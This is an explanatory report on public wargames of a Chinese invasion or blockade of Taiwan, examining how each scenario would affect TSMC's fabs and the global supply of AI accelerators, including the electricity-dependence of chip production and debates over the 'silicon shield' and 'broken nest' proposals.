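# Taiwan invasion and blockade wargames and what they imply for the supply of AI chips

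## Why Taiwan matters for chips, and what a wargame can show

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, separated from mainland China by roughly 160 kilometers of water. The People's Republic of China considers the island part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a state and has left open whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, does most of its manufacturing on the island. Its factories there make most of the world's AI accelerators, the processors built to train or run AI models.

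According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chip industry protects it because both Chinese factories and American consumers depend on its chips, which would make an attack too risky. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022), a news report on a wargame about chip supply, quotes Martijn Rasser, one of the game's designers, who argues instead for spreading the factories to other countries and giving Taiwan security in exchange.

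Since 2022, several American research institutes have published wargames and exercises about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Most focus on ships, aircraft and diplomacy, and cover chips only briefly, if at all.

### From design to finished accelerator

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, design an accelerator by laying out billions of transistors and the wiring between them. They send the design to TSMC as a data file. TSMC uses the file to make masks, which work like stencils for light.

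The next stage happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of one mask onto it, etch away or add material, and start again with the next layer. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of these steps and spends about three months in the fab. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*).

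The wafer yields only the processor. An AI accelerator also needs very fast memory right beside the processor, because AI models move so much data. This memory comes as stacks of chips, made mainly in South Korea. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's main method, they sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries thousands of connections between them, and the whole assembly then goes onto a base that plugs into a circuit board. After the accelerators are tested, other companies build them into servers. Many of these companies are Taiwanese and have plants in several countries.

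Most AI chip design happens in the United States and most of the memory comes from South Korea, while Taiwan does most of the fabrication and advanced packaging. Production needs every stage, so a spare fab elsewhere helps little if its wafers must go to Taiwan for packaging, and spare packaging capacity is useless without wafers.

### What "90 percent" measures

According to *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a report on a blockade wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, TSMC makes over 60 percent of the world's contract-made chips and over 90 percent of advanced ones. Contract-made chips are those one company makes to another's design, so the 60 percent figure excludes chips that firms such as Intel and the big memory producers make to their own designs. TSMC's share by revenue has since grown, to about 70 percent in mid-2025 according to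 the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce. Kumar puts TSMC's share of *all* the world's chips at more than half, but that figure appears to cover only contract-made chips.

The 90 percent figure is harder to pin down, because "advanced" has no fixed meaning. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers (7, 5, 3 and now 2, with smaller numbers for newer generations), but the names no longer correspond to any length on the chip. Cancian's figure refers primarily to 3-nanometer chips. Kumar repeats "more than 90%" without naming a generation. People still cite an older figure, 92 percent, from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. That figure is the share of the world's factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers that was located on the island in 2019. When the same two organizations repeated the study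 for 2022, Taiwan's share by the same measure was 69 percent, and South Korea had the rest.

All of these can be true at once. TSMC has hardly any competition in the newest processes, but broader definitions include more of Samsung's output. Accelerators are generally made on processes near the newest. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their leading accelerators, and the main exceptions are Chinese accelerators, especially Huawei's.

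TSMC's principal fabs stand in four cities along Taiwan's western side, the side that faces China.

- **Hsinchu**, in the northwest, has the headquarters, the main research center and one of two sites for 2-nanometer chips, which went into volume production in late 2025.
- **Taichung**, on the central coast, makes 7-nanometer chips and older generations down to 28.
- **Tainan**, in the south, is the center of 5- and 3-nanometer production.
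- **Kaohsiung**, farther south, is the other 2-nanometer site.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a process from the 5-nanometer family, and their successors, Rubin, use a 3-nanometer one, so Tainan matters more for AI than a count of fabs would suggest. The packaging plants are more spread out, with sites in Taoyuan, Miaoli, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan.

### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

An invasion means landing troops to take the island. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, a CSIS invasion study (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), each invasion begins with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. The Chinese navy surrounds the island, and tens of thousands of soldiers cross the strait. An invasion therefore includes a blockade, so the fabs would lose their shipping as well as suffer any damage from the fighting.

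Legally, a blockade is a wartime operation that stops the ships and aircraft of all countries, including neutral ones, from entering or leaving an enemy's ports and coasts. The blockading state must announce it, enforce it effectively and apply it to all countries equally. This definition fits Taiwan awkwardly because a blockade is an act of war between states, and few governments recognize Taiwan as a state. Cancian avoids this problem by using "blockade" for any Chinese effort to stop sea traffic to Taiwan with ships, submarines or aircraft. This broader definition is more useful for studying chip supply, because a power station runs short of gas whether a coast guard cutter or a torpedo stops the tanker.

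China would probably use a milder word than "blockade", such as "quarantine". A 2024 CSIS study by Bonny Lin and colleagues defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement agencies to control ships or aircraft in a chosen area, whereas the military leads a blockade. The coast guard might demand customs declarations from every cargo ship and board the ones that refuse. *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, published in an Australian policy institute's journal, The Strategist, distinguishes the two by scope. It says a quarantine stops ships with supposed contraband, while a blockade stops everything, including flights.

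These definitions overlap, which can confuse readers who compare the studies. At the mildest level of force in the CSIS blockade game, China's coast guard and maritime militia board merchant ships without opening fire, which Lin and colleagues would call a quarantine. But the two studies expect shipping companies to respond differently. In the blockade game, the big international carriers halt most of their traffic once China declares its zone. In the quarantine study, China wants ships to keep sailing on its terms, and most companies may well comply. Similar coast guard operations could therefore leave Taiwan almost cut off or almost fully supplied, depending on what shipowners and their insurers decide.

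### How a wargame produces a result

In a wargame in the strict sense, opposing players make decisions and rules determine the results. Before play begins, the designers set assumptions about the year, the forces on each side, how much warning there is, and who joins in. Cancian and colleagues called the most likely value of each assumption its base case, and they varied the assumptions between plays to see which ones mattered. Their players acted as military commanders. Political choices, such as whether Japan lets American aircraft fly from its bases, were set before play.

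The rules determine the results of combat. One rule, for example, estimates how many supersonic anti-ship missiles hit a group of warships. The designers assumed that 15 percent of the missiles fail at or soon after launch. The defenders fire two interceptors at each remaining missile, each with a 70 percent chance of success, so both miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Of the missiles that get past the interceptors, 10 percent go astray near the target, and close-in defenses and electronic jamming defeat 70 percent of the rest. Each missile launched therefore has about a 2 percent chance of hitting a ship (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30), and a salvo of 25 scores about half a hit on average.

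The designers then allowed for a 5 percent chance of a disastrous error on either side and put the results into a table for a 20-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 scores no hits, 7 to 13 scores one, 14 to 17 scores two, 18 or 19 scores three, and 20 destroys the whole force. In their worked example, 24 Chinese bombers fire four salvos at three American warships. The rolls of 13, 3, 15 and 2 score three hits in total, putting all three ships out of action.

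The table averages about one hit on the ships per salvo, even excluding rolls of 20. That is twice what the listed probabilities give, and the allowance for disasters does not obviously explain the gap. Readers can check this because the designers published the rule. The Pentagon's own games are classified, so outsiders can't check them this way, and the public hears about the results through remarks about losing quickly.

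One play of a game is called an iteration, and a single iteration can badly mislead. In one of the invasion study's 24 iterations, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Other Chinese strategies did far better, and the designers could identify this result as an outlier only because they had the other iterations to compare it with.

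The CSIS blockade game uses a longer chain of calculations, which extends to chip production. Cancian describes three modules that calculate which merchant ships would be available for the run to Taiwan, how much cargo gets past the Chinese forces, and what those imports mean for Taiwan's economy each week. In 21 of the 26 iterations, the designers fixed in advance how much force each side could use; in the other five, the players were free to escalate. The imports affect the fabs through the electricity supply. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops when electricity falls to 20 percent of the normal supply. The project did not model the wider world economy.

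### Tabletop exercises, and the question of probability

A tabletop exercise has players, like a wargame, but few of the rules. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington institute, ran one on Taiwan's energy supply with a Taiwanese partner. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes how five teams (China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners) went through three scenarios, ranked the ways China might apply pressure and then chose their responses. The Taiwanese players cut power to industry because they judged that a government would do so, without a model to estimate how many wafers would be lost.

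*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a RAND Corporation exercise in which American officials and people from industries that use chips considered what they could do if Taiwan's supply failed. Exercises like these are good at exposing options that nobody has prepared and dependencies that the participants had not noticed. But a different group might choose differently, and the exercise would not show which group was right. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes the results of such exercises as indicative rather than predictive.

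Wargamers disagree about how much rules help. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that wargames are not a way to produce quantitative results from which to extrapolate trends, but Cancian and colleagues argue that evidence-based rules and many iterations let readers draw reasonable conclusions from the range of outcomes. The objection applies more strongly to ship losses, which depend on dice and on what the players happened to try, than to how long a stock of fuel lasts, which is closer to bookkeeping. The blockade study's "Zero Baseline", a calculation of what happens if nothing reaches Taiwan, needs no players.

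Neither kind of exercise gives the probability of a war. Each begins after Beijing has decided to act, and both CSIS studies state that modelling an attack does not mean it is likely. The share of iterations won is also not the odds of winning. The designers labelled 18 of the 24 invasion iterations "pessimistic" and ran that many because they wanted to find out what would break the defense. A different mix would have produced a different share of wins under the same rules. Repetition evens out lucky dice and odd strategies, but an error in a rule affects every iteration.

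The table lists the main public exercises. CNAS staged the earliest, *Dangerous Straits* (2022), with NBC television. It was a single game about an invasion in 2027.

| Exercise | Scenario | Method | Did it model chip production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2022 | Invasion | Wargame, one iteration | No |
| Cancian and colleagues, CSIS, 2023 | Invasion | Rule-based wargame, 24 iterations | No |
| Martin and colleagues, RAND, 2023 | Unification, peaceful or contested, that disrupts chip supply | Tabletop exercise | No; the disruption was the premise |
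| CSIS, 2024 | Quarantine of one port or of the whole island | Scenario study drawing on tabletop exercises and expert surveys | No |
| Cancian, CSIS, 2025 | Blockade, from boarding ships to wider war | Rule-based wargame, 26 iterations | Partly; as manufacturing that depends on electricity |
| FDD, 2025 | Pressure on energy imports, up to a quarantine | Tabletop exercise | No; players decided on cutbacks |

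## What an invasion would do to the chip factories

In their invasion game, Cancian and colleagues asked whether China could take Taiwan in 2026, what would decide the outcome, and how much both sides would lose. They scored each run by whether Taiwan kept its political autonomy and did not count economic damage, so a defense could be scored as successful even if it left every fab on the island idle.

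### How the invasion went

Each turn covers three and a half days, and most iterations ran for about six turns, or three weeks. Chinese troops always got ashore. China's 96 amphibious ships can land about 8,000 troops on the first day, compared with the 90,000 the Allies landed in Normandy, and American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles and submarines keep sinking those ships. China wins if it captures ports or airfields and gets them working before it runs out of amphibious ships, because merchant ships and cargo planes can then bring in the rest of the army.

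The invasion failed in all three iterations of the base scenario. In two of them, Chinese troops ran out of supplies within ten days without taking a major city. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was untenable after three weeks. The United States lost two aircraft carriers each time, along with 7 to 20 other large warships and 168 to 372 aircraft. Chinese missile strikes on air bases destroyed most of those aircraft on the ground. American casualties averaged almost 7,000, including about 3,200 killed. China lost an average of 138 major ships, including 90 percent of its amphibious fleet, and most of the roughly 30,000 Chinese soldiers still on the island would probably have become prisoners.

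The designers then changed the assumptions. In every pessimistic iteration, the JASSM-ER, a long-range missile of which the United States has thousands, cannot hit ships at sea. Most of these iterations add other handicaps, such as a late American start or a slow reaction by Taiwan's army. In "Taiwan stands alone", no other country fights. The designers created "Ragnarok" to find out what China would need to win against American intervention. They concluded that China would need Japan to stay neutral and close its bases to American forces, combined with a shortage of missiles that can hit ships.

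| Scenario | Iterations | Result | How far Chinese forces got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Two quick Chinese defeats; one stalemate trending against China | Port of Tainan in one iteration |
| Pessimistic | 18 | Three Chinese defeats; the rest undecided | On average 17 percent of the island; in the worst cases much of the southern third |
| Optimistic | 1 or 2 | Chinese defeat | A small foothold |
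| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | Chinese victory | Tainan and Kaohsiung after three weeks, Taichung after six, Taipei after ten |
| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory | Steady advance through captured ports and airports |

In the main text, Cancian and colleagues give the number of pessimistic iterations first as 19 and then as 18. Their appendix lists every iteration and labels 18 pessimistic, which brings the total to the stated 24, but it includes only one optimistic iteration, while the main text describes two. Three Chinese defeats out of 18 pessimistic iterations should leave 15 undecided games, but the text reports 13 stalemates and then itemizes only 12: three trending toward China, seven trending against it and two indeterminate. The main finding still holds, because no pessimistic iteration ended in a clear Chinese success.

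From all this, Cancian and colleagues derived four conditions for defeating an invasion:

- Taiwan must resist vigorously.
- The United States must join within days and with its full capabilities, because no supplies can reach the island once the fighting starts.
- American aircraft must be able to fight from bases in Japan.
- The United States must have enough long-range anti-ship missiles that aircraft can launch from outside the reach of Chinese air defenses.

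More money could help most with the shortage of missiles. The designers assumed that the United States would have about 450 LRASMs, an anti-ship missile derived from the JASSM-ER, and American players used all of them within the first week. The 2023 defense budget requested 88 LRASMs and 581 JASSMs, which are built on the same production line, and the designers called those proportions backward. The Pentagon has since ordered more LRASMs, requesting about 200 for 2025. But delivery takes about two years, so most of the increase will arrive after the year in which the game is set. The United States would probably still have only hundreds of these missiles at the start of a war in late 2026.

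Other changes since the game came out in 2023 could help either side. The Philippines, which the base scenario treats as neutral, agreed that year to open four more bases to American forces. China has built barges that link into a long pier, so ships can unload at a beach without a port. Observers first photographed the barges around the start of 2025, and they could help China with the problem that defeated it in most iterations.

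### Why the classified games look worse

These results are more hopeful than what officials have revealed about the Pentagon's own games. In 2021, an Air Force general, Clinton Hinote, told reporters that the American side was losing, and "losing faster". Cancian and colleagues offer several explanations. Classified models rely heavily on data about individual weapons, which describe a missile strike well but may make a landing look faster than it would be. The CSIS designers instead based the Chinese unloading rate on Normandy and Okinawa. Many official games are stress tests designed to find weaknesses, and many cover only the first few days. In some, umpires decide the results by judgment. Planners may also take an opponent's abilities at face value while discounting their own. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, far more than the coalition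 suffered.

The designers call these informed guesses, but the CSIS results give some support to the point about short games. The United States typically lost both of its forward carriers in the first turn or two, before most reinforcements arrived, so the CSIS game would have looked like an American defeat too if the designers had stopped it there.

### From the battle map to the fabs

Cancian and colleagues do not connect their results to TSMC, and their main text mentions neither the company nor any fab. They discuss chips in one passage, where several players argue that destroying Taiwan's industry would disrupt supply chains around the world. Cancian and colleagues add that Taiwanese manufacturers earn 61 percent of the global revenue from making chips at 16 nanometers or smaller. Everything that follows about the fabs is therefore inferred from where the armies went and what they destroyed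 in the games.

Cancian and colleagues report that the Chinese landed in southern Taiwan in 21 of the 24 iterations, because almost half of the defending battalions were in the northern third of the island, around Taipei. Landing in the south takes the invasion toward Tainan and Kaohsiung, where TSMC makes its 5- and 3-nanometer chips and some of its 2-nanometer ones. In the stalemates trending toward China, Chinese forces held, or were about to hold, both cities and much of the southern third of the island. Even in the base scenario, they reached the port of Tainan, less than 20 kilometers from TSMC's fabs, in one iteration in three. The ground map has hexagonal spaces 30 kilometers across, so the game can't show whether soldiers fought over a fab or passed it by.

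A Chinese defeat in ten days would probably leave most fabs outside the ground fighting. A long stalemate could be worse for the southern fabs than a quick victory by either side, because American aircraft would keep bombing captured ports and airfields, possibly for months, while Chinese engineers tried to repair them. In the "Taiwan stands alone" scenario, the defenders fall back from one river line to the next along the western plain, so the front passes through or near all four fab cities.

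### Damage in the fighting

None of the strikes the designers describe targeted fabs. Chinese players bombed bridges and overpasses to slow Taiwan's reinforcements, and Taiwanese players sometimes wrecked their own ports and airfields to keep China from using them. Such damage could disrupt a fab without a direct hit, because fabs need a constant supply of power, water and chemicals and a way to ship wafers. Some fabs are also close to obvious targets. The one in Kaohsiung is a few kilometers from Taiwan's main naval base, and those in Taichung and Hsinchu are each within about ten kilometers of an air base.

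Earthquakes show roughly how sensitive the factories are. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours but lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), partly in ruined wafers. A weaker earthquake nearer Tainan in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Both times the buildings stood, the power grid worked, and suppliers could fly in parts and engineers. According to Cancian and colleagues, even a successful defense leaves Taiwan "without electricity and basic services". Without power, the air filters stop and dust settles in rooms that must be nearly dust-free. Wafers partway through processing would probably be lost, and technicians would have to clean and recalibrate the machines before starting new ones.

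In the first months, who wins matters less for chip supply than the military results suggest, because even a Taiwanese victory would not keep the fabs running during the war. Victory would preserve the staff, ownership and access to foreign suppliers needed to repair them. How long repairs would take depends mainly on whether the most delicate machines survive, which no public wargame has modeled.

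### Disabling the fabs on purpose

Taiwan or its suppliers could also disable the fabs themselves, most simply by doing it remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML can shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines from a distance and that the Dutch government had run an exercise on doing so (McKinney 2024, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*). Taiwan's new technology minister implied that the command could be sent over the internet.

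The weak point of a remote shutdown is the internet connection. Fifteen fiber-optic cables link Taiwan to the rest of the world, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that serve the Taiwanese island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. McKinney points out that China could cut the main cables before an invasion, along with using cyberattacks and jamming. Taiwan has been buying backup capacity from the satellite company OneWeb, but its satellites, unlike Starlink's, do not relay signals to one another, which makes the service easier to jam. Leaders might therefore have to order a shutdown before the landing, when they could still hope that the Chinese fleet was only on exercise.

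Shutting down these machines would stop the production of AI accelerators, because the 5- and 3-nanometer processes depend on them. It would not stop the older lines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The shutdown might also be reversible, which would help if Taiwan wins and wants its fabs back but would be a drawback if the aim is to make sure that China can never use them. Explosives or hammers would do more lasting damage and need no internet connection, but someone would have to be in the building and willing to use them.

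### Could China run a captured fab?

In a 2022 interview with CNN, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force. He argued that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

The technical case that captured factories could not make the newest chips is strong, at least for the first few years. Chinese chipmakers have never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which need regular replacement parts and specialist service. Much of the light-sensitive film comes from a few Japanese companies, and it spoils within months, so even a large stockpile would not last. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. An occupying army could order the engineers back to work, but the process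 has hundreds of steps, and a reluctant engineer could ruin a wafer at many of them.

Liu's claim is weaker for older chips and over longer periods. Chinese companies already run deep ultraviolet machines, and in 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC surprised many Western observers by using them to make 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. McKinney cites this kind of progress to argue that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution for captured equipment too. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. Taking apart dozens of intact ASML machines would presumably speed up such a project.

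If China captured the fabs undamaged, it would probably get some use from the older lines in Taichung long before it could make accelerators in Tainan. Buyers of AI chips elsewhere would gain nothing from either, because China would decide who got the output, and the United States and its allies might refuse to buy it.

### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" argument holds that these losses are a reason to expect peace. McKinney traces the phrase to a 2000 newspaper article by Craig Addison. The original argument was that Taiwan's chips, like Kuwait's oil, were so valuable that the United States would fight to protect them. The argument later came to include China's own dependence on the chips.

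Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, but McKinney argues that the chip industry could still help deter an invasion, because deterrence works by adding harmful consequences to something a government already wants to do. The argument is sound, but the fabs could also be a reason to invade for anyone who thinks China could run them. In 2022, Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist, called for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry.

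American policy may also be weakening the shield. Export controls already keep most of the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China would lose less if a war cut off the supply. The controls also push Chinese companies to develop substitutes. McKinney argues that China will depend less on Taiwan if the substitutes succeed, but may see taking the island as the only way to catch up if they fail.

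A newer objection, raised by critics in Taiwan, is that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan's fabs if it had advanced fabs of its own. In January 2026, Taiwan and the United States reached a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American production. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that goal impossible, and for the next few years the practical obstacles to moving production will probably preserve the American incentive to defend Taiwan's fabs.

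The CSIS game can't settle this argument, because it starts after the shield has failed to deter China, and its designers assumed in all but one iteration that the United States would fight.

### The "broken nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded. The title refers to a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole when the nest falls. McKinney and Harris wanted to deter an invasion without either promising to fight over Taiwan or abandoning it. According to Data Center Dynamics (*Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC*), they wanted the United States and Taiwan to plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" that would make the island unattractive to seize and costly to hold.

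Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, opposed the proposal, arguing that destroying TSMC would do enormous damage to the world economy. McKinney replies that an invasion would do such damage anyway, and that the objection depends on Americans continuing to buy advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan. Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, two American scholars, warned that destroying the fabs would make the worst outcome irreversible. McKinney replies that it is meant to be irreversible, because a threat deters better when nobody can undo the result.

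*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, an article in The National Interest, argues against destroying the fabs because Taiwan's military would need the chips to build missiles during the war. But wafers take months to process, and the CSIS designers expect the most intense air and sea fighting in the first three or four weeks, so Taiwan would mostly fight with the missiles it already had. The article recommends a chip embargo against China instead. This is a more serious alternative because it threatens China with the same loss without destroying anything, though it would not stop China from capturing the fabs and trying to run them.

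Taiwanese officials rejected the idea as well. The island's security chief said in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up TSMC, because China couldn't run it without foreign suppliers. In 2023 the defense minister said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy it. McKinney blames part of this reaction on a Chinese disinformation campaign that presented the proposal as an American plot and left out that it applied only if China invaded. A threat that Taiwan's government publicly rejects is unlikely to deter China.

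The CSIS results suggest that it would also be hard to decide when to carry out the threat. In the base scenario, the invasion fails, usually before Chinese troops take a major city. If Taiwan destroyed its fabs at the first news of a landing, in most of those iterations it would have wrecked its most valuable industry for nothing. Waiting until Chinese troops approached would avoid that mistake, but by then the people and communications needed to destroy the fabs might be gone. Chinese planners can see this too, and may conclude that Taiwan would hesitate. A remote shutdown eases the dilemma because Taiwan could order it early and perhaps reverse it later. McKinney adds that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more believable. But if ASML can reverse a shutdown, Chinese engineers might eventually learn to do so too.

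## How a blockade would stop chip production

A blockade could stop TSMC's fabs without damaging them, because they run on electricity and Taiwan generates most of its electricity from fuel imported by ship. In the CSIS blockade game, set in 2028, Cancian and his co-designers tracked this chain of dependence week by week, for 20 weeks in most iterations. They named no winners, because a blockade ends when one side gives in, and nobody can know beforehand how much hardship Taiwan or China would accept.

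The designers sorted the possible blockades by how much force each side is willing to use.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boarding: coast guard and militia seize merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan constrained: its forces stay in or near its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines: China sinks merchant ships in international waters | Taiwan assertive: its forces attack the Chinese units that stop merchant ships |
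| 3 | Offshore kinetic: China openly attacks merchant ships and their escorts, mainly with missiles | US constrained: American forces fight, but only inside the zone China has closed |
| 4 | Wider war: China also strikes Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan | Wider war: the United States also strikes Chinese forces elsewhere, including on the mainland |

### Why shipping stops first

Every scenario begins with a Chinese notice that ships bound for Taiwan must first stop at a Chinese port for inspection. All the shipping experts the designers interviewed expected commercial lines to obey. Almost all charters contain a clause that ends a ship's insurance in the affected area if permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war with each other. That clause wouldn't apply while China faced Taiwan alone, but it would as soon as the United States joined the fighting.

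Owners could try to buy special war-risk cover, which usually costs several times the actual losses. If 1 percent of the ships entering a war zone are lost, insuring a ship costs 3 to 4 percent of its value. At the same ratio, if 25 percent were lost, the premium would be about as much as the ship is worth. Cancian expects the market to fail well before that, when the loss rate reaches the high single digits.

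Governments would then have to find the ships themselves. In the base case, Taiwan can requisition only ships that fly its flag, which account for 38 percent of the Taiwanese-owned fleet's capacity. Only two of them carry liquefied natural gas (LNG). Half of the Taiwanese sailors and a tenth of the foreign sailors agree to make the trip. Ordinary cargo ships go only as far as Japan, where workers transfer the goods to the requisitioned ships. The requisitioned ships then follow the Japanese island chain south, staying inside Japanese waters, before crossing about 70 miles of open sea to Taiwan.

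### How much gets through

A computer simulation determines which ships arrive when China uses boardings and submarine attacks. Getting through undetected is nearly impossible, because even a ship that turns off its transmitters near Guam has a 91 percent chance of being identified within four hours. Against open missile attacks, the ships sail in convoys of up to 100, and China can fire up to 200 missiles at each convoy during the five-hour crossing.

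Merchant ships are hard to sink. In the tanker war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, Exocet missiles sank only about 8 percent of the ships they hit, although they damaged 28 percent beyond worthwhile repair. Gas is harder to deliver than other cargo because it needs special ships and terminals. According to FDD, Taiwan's three main LNG terminals are all on the west coast, within range of Chinese missiles, and a tanker arriving from Japan would have to sail around the island to reach them.

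### The rule for chips

The third module calculates how much electricity Taiwan can generate from the cargo. Taiwan starts with enough gas for 12 days, coal for 45 and oil for 146. The gas stock is small because LNG has to be kept at minus 162 degrees Celsius and some of it continuously evaporates. Power stations normally use very little oil, despite the large stock. To stretch these supplies in the model, Taiwan diverts coal and gas from industry to power stations, requires users to save electricity and lets private generators burn oil.

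The model gives chip and electronics makers priority for the remaining electricity. When Taiwan has 80 or 60 percent of its normal supply, other industries take the cuts. At 40 percent, the model cuts the supply to chip and electronics makers by 44 percent so that homes keep a minimum. At 20 percent, these manufacturers get 8 percent of the electricity they used before the blockade, and nearly all production stops.

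Cancian attaches three conditions to this rule. Chipmakers must have priority for water as well as power. Aircraft must still be able to carry finished chips out. Either civilian aircraft must get permission to bring in hazardous chemicals and gases, or military aircraft must carry them. Imports by sea don't limit chip production in the model, because the materials are neither heavy nor bulky.

### If nothing gets through

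The Zero Baseline applies the rule to a total blockade. In week 3, the gas is gone and electricity drops to 73 percent of normal. Most other manufacturing falls by half as parts and materials run out, but chip production continues. In week 9, the coal runs out, electricity drops to 24 percent, and chip production stops along with nearly everything else. In week 21, the oil runs out too, leaving 17 percent from nuclear and renewable power. (The report's executive summary has the coal lasting only seven weeks.)

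Chipmakers would see little warning of a shutdown in their own output. Electricity falls from over 70 percent to 24 percent when the coal runs out, with no stage in between at which the fabs would run at reduced power. An advanced wafer takes about three months to make, so all the advanced chips a fab shipped before stopping in week 9 would come from wafers it had started before the blockade.

Preparation would keep the fabs running longer. With compulsory energy savings, a rationing plan and two more weeks of fuel than in the base case, chip production falls to half in week 12 and most economic activity stops in week 18. In a third scenario, where Taiwan has replaced nuclear power and some coal with gas and renewables, the same happens in weeks 3 and 7. Counting a week at half production as half a week, the fabs would make about 14 weeks' worth of normal production in the prepared case,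 8 in the base case and 4 in the gas and renewables case.

### When some ships arrive

Some supplies reach Taiwan in every other scenario. Cancian reports electricity for each but rarely mentions chips, so the last column below is inferred from the rule. The low point in the convoy scenario comes from the designers' presentation in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

| Scenario | US forces involved? | Electricity compared with normal | Chip production (inferred) |
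|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding; Taiwan holds back | No | Below 50 percent from week 9 | Reduced from about week 9 |
| Boarding; Taiwan attacks the boarders | No | Never below 61 percent; recovers after week 10 | Continues |
| Submarines and mines; Taiwan fights alone | No | About 80 percent for six weeks; a third by week 10 | Continues at first, then drops sharply |
| Submarines and mines; the US joins | Yes | 100 percent from week 7 | Continues |
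| Convoy battles | Yes | Falls to 35 percent at one point; normal by week 13 | Interrupted, then recovers |
| China bombs the power grid; US forces stay inside the closed zone | Yes | Zero in week 5; never above 10 percent afterward | Stops |
| The same, with a hardened grid | Yes | Never below 47 percent; normal by week 20 | Reduced, then recovers |

American forces make the biggest difference against submarines. Taiwan's own anti-submarine effort collapses by the second week, when it runs out of weapons and suitable ships. American aircraft, submarines and surface ships end the threat in about a month. Sending Taiwan more weapons without joining the fight barely helps. Preparation helps much more. If Taiwan can call on most of the ships its companies own, it keeps electricity at around 75 to 80 percent. But it loses over 1,000 merchant ships and has only 26 left after 20 weeks, so the fabs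 couldn't count on that electricity for much longer.

The convoy battles eventually return Taiwan's economy to normal, but the United States loses 25 warships and 206 fighters. For chipmakers, the low point matters more than the recovery, because a few bad days can ruin months of work in progress. At 35 percent, the rule would give them less than 56 percent of their usual power.

In the scenario where China bombs the power grid, cargo imports return to normal in week 11 but the power stays off, so getting ships through is not enough to restore chip production. The hardened version assumes that each ton of bombs does half as much damage and that repair crews work twice as fast. The designers admit this may be optimistic, but if it is even partly right, protecting transformers and power stations could do more for chip production in a war on this scale than adding convoys. Such a war would also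 expose the fabs to the damage described in the previous section.

Whether the United States would fight is uncertain. Eric Heginbotham, one of the designers, noticed that all the American teams were reluctant to escalate in the five games where players could choose how far to go. One team refused to escort convoys. At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, argued that the United States should stay out of such a war and deal with the loss of chips by investing elsewhere.

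### Can a fab run on half its power?

Under the rule, chip production falls with the power supply. A single fab's output doesn't, because air handling, cooling and other building systems use a large share of its electricity whether or not it is making chips. A fab can't manage with 12 hours of power a day the way homes do in week 9 of the Zero Baseline.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas forced the local utility to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. Samsung had some warning, and power returned within days, but the fab did not return to normal until the end of March. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers. A short dip like the one in the convoy scenario could therefore reduce production far more than the rule suggests.

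The rule makes more sense for the whole industry than for a single fab. With 56 percent of its usual power, TSMC could close some fabs and run the others normally. The supply of AI chips would then depend on which ones it kept open. Giving priority to the Tainan fabs and the packaging plants could preserve much of the accelerator supply, while splitting the power evenly among all its plants might preserve very little. With 8 percent, TSMC probably couldn't even keep all its cleanrooms clean.

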